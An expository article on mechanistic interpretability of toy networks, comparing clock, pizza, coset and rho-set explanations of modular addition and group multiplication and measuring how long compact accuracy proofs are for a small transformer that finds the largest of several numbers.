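The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the point halfway between the positions of a and b. For a given answer, all these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around the different lines look like slices of a pizza. The direction of the midpoint gives half the summed angle, which the MLP then has to double. Doubling it requires absolute values, which ReLU units can easily produce, whereas the clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs.

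The two algorithms give different scores:

- clock: cos(wₖ(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| × cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, and it is hard to tell which slice it is in. Modulus 7 shows the effect. Apart from their order, four pairs add up to 1, and the right answer gets these scores:

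| Pair | Clock, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 1 and 2 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.52 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.12 |

With a single frequency, the pizza algorithm still gives the right answer for 2 and 6, but that answer scores only 0.08 above the next candidate, so a small error in the weights could change the result. Adding a frequency on which 2 and 6 are not nearly opposite increases the margin to 0.76. A pizza network needs several frequencies partly because each one gives a small margin for some pairs, which the others can increase.

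Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the constant-attention network. When they kept just one circle of its embedding, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. The network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 100% accurate with all six, while the standard transformer needed only three circles to reach 100%. They also measured how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b, from 0 (it depends only on a − b) to 1 (it does not depend on a − b). The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

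Both networks add modulo 59, and the same lookup table describes their answers. Applied to the other network, either network's explanation would still predict every answer correctly, but it would predict the wrong logits. Knowing that a network performs the task perfectly is therefore not enough to determine which explanation fits it.

Many networks fitted neither description cleanly. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with attention settings between constant and standard, and found mostly pizzas near one end and clocks near the other. But only about 34% of their one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed their test for circles. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which they left for future study. The test was strict, so some networks that failed it may have used an untidy version of a known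 algorithm. Still, in these experiments the short explanation applied to a minority of the networks that had learned the task.

### Does one description cover both?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that this variety is mostly superficial, and that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs all follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

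The theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. For example, 26 is the only number from 0 to 65 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 6 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks instead use groups of numbers that are close together on the circle for a given frequency. A neuron with that frequency becomes active for a group that includes the right answer, and combining several frequencies identifies that answer.

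Their main evidence is that the inputs to first-layer neurons, before the ReLU, closely match a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency. They found this in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the MLPs, they could replace every neuron in every layer with sums of such waves and keep 100% test accuracy, but the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that neurons compute products of waves, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the values after the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves produces products of them.

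McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose that a network with modulus n picks m frequencies at random and adds up their cosines with equal weight. The right answer then leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead of more than 0.4. Nanda and colleagues found a similar number, three to five, in networks with this modulus and design. For a modulus of one million, the same calculation gives 12 frequencies, while the lookup table would have a trillion entries. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. So for larger moduli, the statement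 of the algorithm can be much shorter relative to a lookup table than it is for 113.

However, MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every available frequency, about n/2 in total. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They also do not know how many neurons each frequency needs, which they think must be known to fully understand the task.

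The template is broad because it leaves out how the weights carry out each step, including whatever makes a clock's scores differ from a pizza's. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the two differ much. They examined one clock and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, looking at the inputs to the ReLU for neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, rather than lying on a circle, as the clock algorithm does. Hundreds of newly trained networks were similar too, with neurons tending to respond most strongly when a and b were close together, whether attention was constant or standard. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

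This is good evidence that the two kinds of network feed their MLPs in nearly the same way. The gap between 0.17 and 0.85 in how their logits depend on a − b still needs an explanation. Part of the gap may arise because networks correct the pizza's weak pairs to different degrees. Yip and colleagues found that supposed pizza networks have logits closer to the clock formula than expected, because extra frequencies, at twice each key frequency, compensate for those pairs.

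Some trained networks also have logits that match the clock formula very closely. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that add modulo 31 scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on the same scale, and adding the pizza formula to the clock formula raised the explained variance by at most 0.12 percentage points. Those networks have separate weights for a and b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found no dependence on a − b in networks that keep the two inputs apart. They attribute this to a third arrangement, a doughnut-shaped surface rather than the clock's circle or the pizza's disc.

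*Grokking Can Be Steered* also shows that the wrong formula can explain much of the variance. The clock formula explained 81% of the variance when fitted to artificial scores from a perfect pizza, and the pizza formula did equally well on a perfect clock. A wrong formula might therefore be expected to explain around 80%, although the exact figure probably depends on the modulus and the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues report 95% for their main network, which is well above that level, but 63.9% for their two-frequency network, which is below it.

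## What did the first explanations of modular addition and group multiplication leave out?

The formulas for the clock and the pizza don't explain how the MLP turns its input waves into its output waves. Zhong and colleagues checked that a pizza network's MLP doubles the angle, but only by running it on every pair of inputs, so the explanation of that step was a lookup table. This was a large omission because the MLP holds 58% of the parameters in the network that adds modulo 113.

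The first explanation of networks that multiply group elements had a gap in the same place. In both cases, trying to prove something about the networks helped show how much the explanation had left out.

### The MLP as a sum of rectangles

Yip and colleagues studied the MLP of a pizza network that correctly adds every pair of numbers modulo 59. The MLP has 512 neurons, which read and write vectors of 128 numbers. They found that each neuron works almost entirely at one of the network's four key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). For most neurons, that frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the input to the ReLU and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights.

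Two angles then describe most of what a neuron does. Its input phase, φ, determines which inputs activate it most, and its output phase determines which candidate answers it raises or lowers. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, and the input phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

Let s be half the summed angle, wₖ(a + b)/2, and let t be the angle of a candidate answer, wₖc. Apart from a factor that is the same for every neuron of that frequency, a neuron adds this much to the candidate's score:

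w × ReLU(cos(s + φ)) × cos(t + 2φ)

Here w is a positive number that differs from neuron to neuron. Adding up these terms is like estimating the area under a curve by cutting it into rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle, with w as its width and the rest of the expression as its height. With more and more neurons, the sum would approach an integral, the exact area:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t) = ⅔ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), taken over a full turn

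The result is two-thirds of the clock formula's score. One can see why by measuring each phase from a different starting point:

1. Replace φ with θ = s + φ. Since the integral covers a full turn, it makes no difference where the turn starts.
2. The first factor becomes ReLU(cos θ), which no longer depends on a or b.
3. The second factor becomes cos(2θ + t − 2s), which equals cos(t − 2s) cos 2θ − sin(t − 2s) sin 2θ.
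4. The sine term adds up to zero, because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign.
5. That leaves cos(t − 2s) multiplied by the area under ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ, which is always ⅔.

So the angle doubles because each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. If the two phases were equal, the same steps would give a score that peaks at half the sum.

A few neurons are enough to get close. Take 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7 again, with k = 1, and suppose that eight neurons have input phases of 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on. Half the summed angle is 206 degrees, which leaves four of the neurons inactive. The others have activations of 0.43, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.33. For the candidate answer 1, their output weights are −0.62, 0.78, 0.62 and −0.78, so their contributions add up to 0.77. Each rectangle is an eighth of a turn wide, or 0.785 radians, which makes the total area 0.61. The exact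 integral is 0.67. The other candidates work the same way:

| Candidate answer | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rectangles | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.39 | −0.12 | −0.15 | −0.54 | −0.55 |
| Exact integral | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

### How much of the MLP does the integral explain?

Yip and colleagues measured the fit by dividing the error of the rectangles by the average size of the integral. On this scale, answering zero every time would score 1. Running the network on every input gave errors between 0.03 and 0.05 for the four key frequencies, so the MLP approximates the integral very closely.

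They also wanted a guarantee that did not require checking every input. The function being integrated changes by at most 2 per radian, whatever a, b and c are, so the error of each rectangle has a bound that depends only on the rectangle's width and position. A program can add up these bounds in one pass through the neurons. A second term accounts for the small differences between each output phase and twice the input phase. The resulting error bounds were between 0.48 and 0.70.

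These guarantees are below 1, so they show that the integral explains something, but they are at least ten times as large as the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete understanding of the numerical integration. Where some rectangles overlap and their neighbours leave a gap, the two errors partly cancel, and they know of no way to calculate by how much without a lot of computation. They did improve the bounds once, by noticing that the relevant part of the curve repeats every half turn, which let them slot the rectangles from one half between those from the other. This lowered the bounds from 0.50–0.73 to 0.40–0.59, for an integral with an average size of 0.85.

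The result covers the MLP's main contribution at each key frequency. It leaves out several smaller terms, such as the MLP's biases and the signals that bypass it, so the result does not bound accuracy, and the account is not yet a full explanation.

It also fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting weights:

- In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input as in its output, leaving aside neurons whose largest component was a constant. In 27 more, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons failed this test.
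- Of those 100 networks, 78 had output phases close to twice the input phases at every key frequency.
- In 54 of the 100, the input phases were roughly evenly spaced.

The 100 networks give 358 cases, one for each key frequency in each network. In 82% of them, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and the median guarantee for those cases was 47% of the average integral. The integral therefore describes most of these networks, but a substantial minority depart from it.

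### How many numbers does the account need?

Yip and colleagues do not report how many numbers their explanation contains, but they list what a complete version should include, so its length can be roughly estimated. It would need a width, an angle and a frequency label for each of the 512 neurons, plus the four frequencies themselves, for a total of 3 × 512 + 4 = 1,540 values. The MLP has 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072 weights, about 85 times as many.

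This count doesn't include the numbers that specify where the waves are located in the vectors that the MLP reads and writes. Each wave needs a cosine direction and a sine direction for the input, and another two for the output. Each direction is a list of 128 numbers, so four frequencies add 2,048 numbers. This brings the total to about 3,600, or roughly one for every 37 weights.

That is a large reduction, but the description is still far longer than the ten numbers that were enough to state the algorithm for the network that adds modulo 113. The estimate also describes an idealised MLP and leaves out the structureless error, which takes at least one entry per weight to list. Yip and colleagues call the approach highly labour-intensive and think it needs automated tools to be of practical use.

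### Secondary frequencies

The integral leads to the pizza formula, which gives a pair weak scores if a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. But Yip and colleagues found that the pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the network's actual logits, while the clock formula explained 98%. The network they had explained as a pizza therefore appeared to be using the clock formula.

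They resolved this by splitting the ReLU into two parts, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The absolute-value part alone fits the pizza formula, which explains 99% of its variance, compared with 85% for the clock formula. The x/2 part should contribute nothing according to the integral, but in the trained network it makes a small contribution that evens out the scores.

This contribution comes from a second, weaker frequency in each neuron, which is almost always double the main one. A neuron with a main frequency of 12 also responds slightly at 24. For a main frequency of 22, the double is 44, which has the same cosine as 15 when the modulus is 59. The input phase at the second frequency is twice the main phase plus half a turn.

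That half turn makes the correction work in the right direction. The main frequency multiplies a pair's scores by |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for the weak pairs. The second frequency adds a multiple of −cos(wₖ(a − b)), which is close to 1 for those same pairs and close to −1 when a and b are nearly equal. Modulus 7 shows the effect if we suppose, for illustration, that the correction has a quarter of the main term's strength:

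| Pair | Main frequency alone | With the second frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The correction reduces the ratio of the strongest pair's strength to the weakest's from 4.5 to about 1.7. The scores then depend less on the difference between a and b, so they look more like those of a clock.

The pizza account identified the main mechanism correctly but missed a part of the computation that the network uses on the inputs where the main mechanism is weakest. Including it lengthens the explanation by at least one number per neuron, or 512 in total, for the strength of each neuron's second frequency. The phases of the second frequencies add almost no length because they follow from the main phases.

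### Groups and representations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to get an element of the set. One element leaves every other unchanged when combined with it, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and the bracketing of a longer combination doesn't affect the result. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, in which combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. The order matters in this group. For example, swapping the first and second objects and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. A network that learns to combine any two of these rearrangements has 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

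A representation assigns a square matrix to each element, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices rotate a plane by a given angle. The rearrangements of five objects have several representations. The sign representation assigns the number 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The standard representation uses four-by-four matrices. If five equally spaced points in four dimensions stand for the five objects, each matrix moves the points in the same way as its rearrangement moves the objects.

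*A Toy Model of Universality* proposes that networks multiply group elements as follows:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs a and b into their matrices.
2. The MLP multiplies the two matrices, which gives the matrix of the product ab.
3. For each candidate c, the output weights multiply this matrix by the matrix of c's inverse and add up the diagonal of the result.

The last number, called the character, is largest when c is the right answer, because undoing c then leaves every object in place. For the standard representation, the character is the number of objects left in place minus one. The right answer scores 4, and every other candidate scores at most 2, since even a single swap moves two objects.

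This algorithm includes the clock as a special case. For rotations, the character is 2 cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), and each key frequency is a separate representation. The description is therefore no longer than the clock's, but it covers every finite group.

The evidence resembles that for modular addition. The main network for five objects used two representations, sign and standard, and a weighted sum of their characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using that sum in place of the real logits reduced the loss by 70%, and deleting the remainder from the logits made no difference. The embedding matrices had 17 of a possible 120 independent dimensions, which matches the 16 + 1 entries in the two representations' matrices. Other networks used different representations, but according to the paper they all followed the algorithm. The paper concludes that it can "completely characterize"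 the family of circuits that networks learn on this task.

Multiplying matrices requires multiplying their entries, but a ReLU doesn't multiply its inputs. The paper found the matrix product in the MLP's activations but didn't show how the neurons compute it.

### The coset explanation

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) described the same kind of network differently, using subgroups and their cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave the first object where it is. Its cosets divide the whole group into equal-sized blocks. One block contains the rearrangements that send the first object to the second place, another contains those that send it to the third, and so on.

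They observed that a neuron's input weights are roughly constant on cosets. The two inputs' contributions cancel when the product ab is in a particular set, such as all rearrangements that send the second object to the fourth place. The neuron's output weights are lower for candidate answers in that set than for the others. An active neuron is therefore evidence that the right answer is outside its set, and the network finds the answer by elimination.

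Their tests altered a network and measured whether it still worked. The results agreed with the coset explanation, but later researchers repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53, which can't use it. Since 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups except the trivial ones, and so no useful cosets. These were the average accuracies over 128 runs for each group:

| Change to the network | Five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
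|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The tests could have refuted the coset explanation, but both kinds of network respond to them in nearly the same way, so the results are only weak evidence for it.

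The observation about cosets was correct but incomplete. Many different input weights cancel on the right set, and some of them would make a network perform badly. The rule for output weights only specifies which ones are lower. The explanation also omitted the output biases, which are large in trained networks.

### What connects the two explanations

The same researchers who ran the tests modulo 53 found further structure that explains how the ReLUs perform the computation. Their explanation uses ρ-sets, where ρ (the Greek letter rho) stands for a representation. A ρ-set is a small set of vectors that each of the representation's matrices only rearranges. In the standard representation, the smallest ρ-set is the five points in the picture above.

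The idea is easier to follow with places instead of vectors. Suppose the network applies rearrangement b and then a, and gives each place a fixed numerical label. It has one neuron for each pair of a starting place j and a final place i. Rearrangement b moves the object at j to a middle place, and a moves the object at a possibly different middle place to i. The neuron subtracts the label of the first middle place from the label of the second and applies ReLU. If ab moves the object from j to i, the two middle places are the same and the neuron outputs zero. Otherwise, it may output a positive number, which counts against every candidate that moves the object from j to i.

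Here is an invented example with three places, labelled 1, 2 and 3. Let b swap the first two objects and let a then swap the objects in the last two places. The object that started in place 1 ends in place 3, the one from place 2 ends in place 1, and the one from place 3 ends in place 2. Nine neurons give the six candidates these penalties:

| Where the candidate sends the objects from places 1, 2 and 3 | Penalty |
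|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (the right answer) | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 |

If the labels are all different, only the right answer can have a penalty of zero. A wrong candidate matches some middle places with the wrong partners, so the differences between their labels are nonzero. These differences add up to zero, so at least one is positive, and the ReLU turns it into a penalty.

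The labels reach the neurons through the representation's matrices, as *A Toy Model of Universality* had found, and each neuron is inactive on the set that Stander, Yu and colleagues had identified. Both earlier explanations had therefore described part of the mechanism. The ρ-set explanation also explains why networks learn some representations much more often than others of the same size, which *A Toy Model of Universality* had found but left unexplained. Combining the standard representation with the sign gives another set of four-by-four matrices, which networks rarely learn. The smallest ρ-set for that representation has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 10 × 10 = 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

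### How short are the proofs?

If a network follows the ρ-set explanation exactly, its scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer. In the example, every other choice of a and b would give the same six penalties, but to different candidates. Checking one pair of inputs therefore shows how accurate such a network is on every pair.

A trained network only comes close to this ideal, so a compact proof needs two more steps. It calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones, and counts an input as correct only if the right answer's lead in the idealised network is larger than that difference. The researchers applied this method to 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, each with 128 neurons and 46,200 parameters. They obtained the following results:

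| Method | Average time | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force proof | 2.20 seconds | 100% |
| Coset explanation | not given | 0% |
| ρ-set explanation, all 100 networks | 0.75 seconds | 50.4% |
| ρ-set explanation, the 55 networks that fit it on inspection | 0.75 seconds | 91.7% |

The proofs from the ρ-set explanation were about three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Most of the bounds were close to either 100% or zero, so the average of 50.4% is misleading. The speedup should grow with the size of the group, because the work rises with the cube of the number of elements for brute force and with the square for the ρ-set proofs.

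A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and the researchers acknowledge that some of theirs may have been needlessly pessimistic. All 100 networks, including those for which no proof worked, had the properties that the two earlier explanations describe, but these properties are not enough to show that a network gets the right answers.

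In some of the networks where the ρ-set proofs failed, neurons that should have shared one set of labels used different ones. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. Others had no neuron for some of the necessary pairs of vectors. The researchers suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular-addition MLP approximates an integral. Failures were more common for some other groups. The explanation didn't fit 48% of the networks for rearrangements of four objects, or 78% of those for the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps.

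### Did the better explanations get longer?

The answer depends on the yardstick. In words, the ρ-set explanation is clearly longer than the three steps it improves on. But it leaves fewer numbers to read off the network. Take a neuron that uses the standard representation and the five-point ρ-set. A rough estimate of what each explanation leaves open is:

| Explanation | What remains to be specified for one neuron | Numbers |
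|---|---|---|
| None | all of its weights | 360 |
| Cosets | five input values and 120 output weights | 125 |
| Representations | three four-by-four matrices | 48 |
| ρ-sets | its strength | 1 |

The count in the last row excludes both the neuron's pair of vectors, which is chosen from a short list, and a vector of four numbers that all neurons in the circuit share. Even so, the most faithful of the three explanations is also the shortest by this count, at least for the networks that fit it.

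For modular addition, by contrast, the explanation grew longer when Yip and colleagues added secondary frequencies, because the better fit required more numbers. Greater fidelity can therefore lengthen an explanation by recording another component, or shorten it by revealing a rule that connects components already listed. In the group networks, the new rule reduced the check of the idealised network from 14,400 inputs to one, and most of the remaining computation went into bounding how far the trained weights deviate from the ideal.

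## How long is a proof that a small transformer finds the largest number?

Gross and colleagues had already needed to bound the deviations of trained weights in a simpler setting, a transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They call the task Max-of-K, where K is how many numbers the network reads. They wrote 102 proofs of accuracy, some using more of their explanation than others, and ran them on 151 networks trained from different random starting weights. The results are probably the most direct measurement of the trade-off between an explanation's length and its fidelity.

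### The network and its algorithm

The network has one layer with a single attention head, and no MLP or biases. Its vectors are 32 numbers long, which gives the following parameter count:

| Part of the network | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of 64 tokens | 64 × 32 | 2,048 |
| Embedding of four positions | 4 × 32 | 128 |
| Attention: four matrices | 4 × 32 × 32 | 4,096 |
| Unembedding | 32 × 64 | 2,048 |
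| Total | | 8,320 |

Each network was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible sequences.

The algorithm statement takes two lines:

1. Pay exponentially more attention to larger numbers.
2. Copy whatever receives the attention to the output.

Without an MLP, the network reduces to a few tables. One has 64 × 64 entries and gives the attention score for each number when a particular number comes last in the sequence, which is where the network produces its answer. The scores hardly depend on the last number, but they rise by about 1.24 for each step up in the number being attended to. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. In the sequence 10, 20, 38, 40, the 40 gets about 92% of the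 attention and the 38 gets nearly all the rest. Sequences with several numbers just below the largest are harder. In 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets only 53%.

Another 64 × 64 table gives the effect of each attended number on each logit. A number's effect on its own logit is on average about 22 higher than its effect on the others, so the head copies the number it attends to. The copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this hardly matters because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

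The order of the numbers is also unimportant. When Gross and colleagues deleted the effect of position on the attention scores, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The last number also has a small effect on the logits through a direct path that bypasses the attention head.

### The cubic proof

Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force proof, which covers all 16.8 million sequences, takes 2⁴⁷ operations, or about 140 trillion.

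Their next proof is called cubic because its cost grows with the cube of the number of tokens. It has four steps:

1. Multiply the matrices together once and store the results as five tables: attention by number, attention by position, copying by number, copying by position, and the direct path.
2. Replace mixed sequences with simpler ones. Take 7, 23, 40, 12, and suppose that the network is right on both 7, 7, 40, 12 and 23, 23, 40, 12. Attention takes a weighted average, so the lead of any wrong answer over 40 in the mixed sequence lies between its leads in the two simpler ones. If both of those leads are negative, the network must be right on the mixed sequence too.
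3. Assume that the numbers before the last one are in the worst possible order. This loses little, since order has little effect.
4. Count the sequences that must be correct. Suppose that 40 is the largest number, 12 comes last, and two places remain to fill. If 30 different fillers pass the test, then all 30 × 30 ways of filling the two places are safe. The 40 can be in any of three positions, so the program counts 3 × 900 = 2,700 sequences as correct.

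This leaves about 180,000 cases to check, and each takes only some lookups and a weighted average. The whole proof takes about 2²⁵ operations (34 million) and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Guaranteeing the same accuracy without using any knowledge of how the network works would require running it on 95.3% of all sequences.

The cubic proof hardly uses the two-line algorithm. It relies on the way this architecture splits into separate paths and on the small effect of position. It looks up each attention score in a table and doesn't use the fact that the scores rise steadily with the size of the number. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't have to say much about what the network was doing until they needed even shorter proofs.

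### Proofs that use the algorithm

A shorter proof can't check every combination of the largest number, the last number and a filler, so it has to treat all the fillers together and assume the worst case.

The exponential falloff in attention helps here. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, a filler that received all the attention would typically raise some wrong logit by about 43 relative to the others. But a filler one step below the largest number gets only about a third as much attention as the largest, which reduces the increase to about 13. At three steps below, the increase is about 1.1, and at four steps it is 0.3. The largest number usually gives its own logit a lead of at least 7. So if all the fillers are a few steps below the largest number, even the worst of them is harmless, and the proof doesn't need to check them individually.

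The program therefore requires a minimum gap between the largest number and the fillers, usually between 1 and 5. It counts any sequence with a smaller gap as wrong, even if the network gets it right. For the same network, it counts about 6.9% of the sequences as wrong for this reason. A simple search for the best gaps would take longer than the brute-force proof, but that search doesn't count towards the proof's length.

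The guaranteed accuracy also falls when the program finds the worst case of two quantities separately, although both depend on the same number. Suppose the two quantities are 10 and −10 for one number, and −10 and 10 for another. They always add up to zero, but their separate minimums add up to −20. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving one quantity's average for each number into the other quantity before taking the minimums. In the example, this gives the correct minimum of zero. In the proofs, it raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

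They also tried replacing the attention table with two lists of 64 numbers. Multiplying an entry from one list by an entry from the other gives an approximate score. The list for the last number is nearly constant, and the list for the attended number rises with that number's size. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the table, so the approximation is very good. The proof still needs a bound on the approximation's error, and the computation needed for that bound depends on whether the program first multiplies the attention matrices together.

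These are the main results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with two lists for attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, with two lists and a cheaper bound on the remainder | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

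Gross and colleagues round the operations and the unexplained dimensionality to the nearest power of two, so two proofs with the same figure can differ by almost a factor of two. Their figure for brute force also looks high. Based on the matrix sizes, one run of the network takes roughly 50,000 operations, which would put the brute-force total near 2⁴⁰. Even with that lower total, the cubic proof would take about 30,000 times fewer operations than brute force.

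### Are the proofs shorter than the network?

The shorter proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹⁴ separate numbers from the network unexplained, or 4,096 to 16,384. That is about as many as the network's 8,320 parameters, which is just over 2¹³. Because of rounding, the lowest figure could stand for as few as 2,900 numbers, but that is still more than a third of the parameter count.

The cubic proof leaves more numbers unexplained than the network has parameters. Its five tables have 3 × 64 × 64 + 2 × 4 × 64 = 12,800 entries, which agrees with the rounded figure of 2¹⁴ and is about one and a half times the parameter count. The tables can have more entries than the network has parameters because each 64 × 64 table is a product of matrices that pass everything through vectors of only 32 numbers, so its entries don't vary independently. The proof doesn't use this dependence, so all the entries count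 as unexplained.

With the two lists in place of the attention table, the copying table probably accounts for most of the length of the shortest explanation. It has 4,096 (2¹²) entries, even though it implements the simplest part of the algorithm statement, "Copy whatever receives the attention." Gross and colleagues could not bound this table efficiently without multiplying out its matrices. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through vectors of length 32.

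The proofs also take far more operations than the practical minimum of about one per parameter. The sub-cubic proof takes about 250 per parameter, and the cubic proof about 4,000.

### Twenty numbers instead of four

The proofs do save an enormous amount compared with checking every input, and the saving grows with the length of the sequence. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer sequences or larger sets of numbers and reused the same proofs. For sequences of 20 numbers, they estimate that brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, around 2⁷⁰ times the cost of training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes:

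| Numbers in the sequence | Brute-force operations | Cubic proof operations | Accuracy guaranteed by the cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |

This change comes from the growth of the lookup table, not from greater compression of the network. Going from four positions to 20 raises the number of possible sequences from 2²⁴ to 2¹²⁰ but adds only 16 × 32 = 512 parameters. The unexplained dimensionality of the cubic proof stays at about 2¹⁴, so the length of the explanation relative to the network barely changes.

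The proof compares less favorably with the network when the set of numbers is larger. When Gross and colleagues doubled the set from 64 numbers to 128, for sequences of ten numbers, the unexplained dimensionality of the cubic proof rose from 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶. The tables have an entry for every pair of numbers, so doubling the set makes them four times as large, while the embedding and unembedding matrices only double in size if the vectors keep the same number of dimensions.

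### Why do small errors lead to loose bounds?

The attention table is a product of four matrices: an embedding for the last number, two attention matrices, and an embedding for the number that receives the attention. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked like random noise. The proof must bound the error in the attention scores, which is the product of these four remainders.

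The true error is small. In the most closely studied network, it changes the difference between any two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. These are raw scores, before the network divides them by about 5.7. Increasing a number by one raises its raw score by about 7, so the error is at most about a quarter of that, too little to make the network score a smaller number above a larger one.

To find the value of 1.85, one has to multiply the four matrices together, and this is the work that a cheaper proof tries to avoid. Cheaper methods bound the error from facts about each matrix:

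| Method | Bound on the error | Equivalent steps in the size of a number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and read off the largest difference | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the matrices and find the most the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch a vector and multiply the four results | 43 | 6 |
| Follow the largest differences through one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
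| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | about 390 |

The third row shows how the error compounds. The four matrices can stretch a vector by factors of up to about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. Their product could stretch a vector that much only if each matrix produced exactly the vector that the next one stretches most. The matrices in the trained network don't line up like this, and their product stretches a vector by no more than 7.6. But a proof has to demonstrate this rather than assume it, and the only way Gross and colleagues found to get the exact figure was to multiply the matrices.

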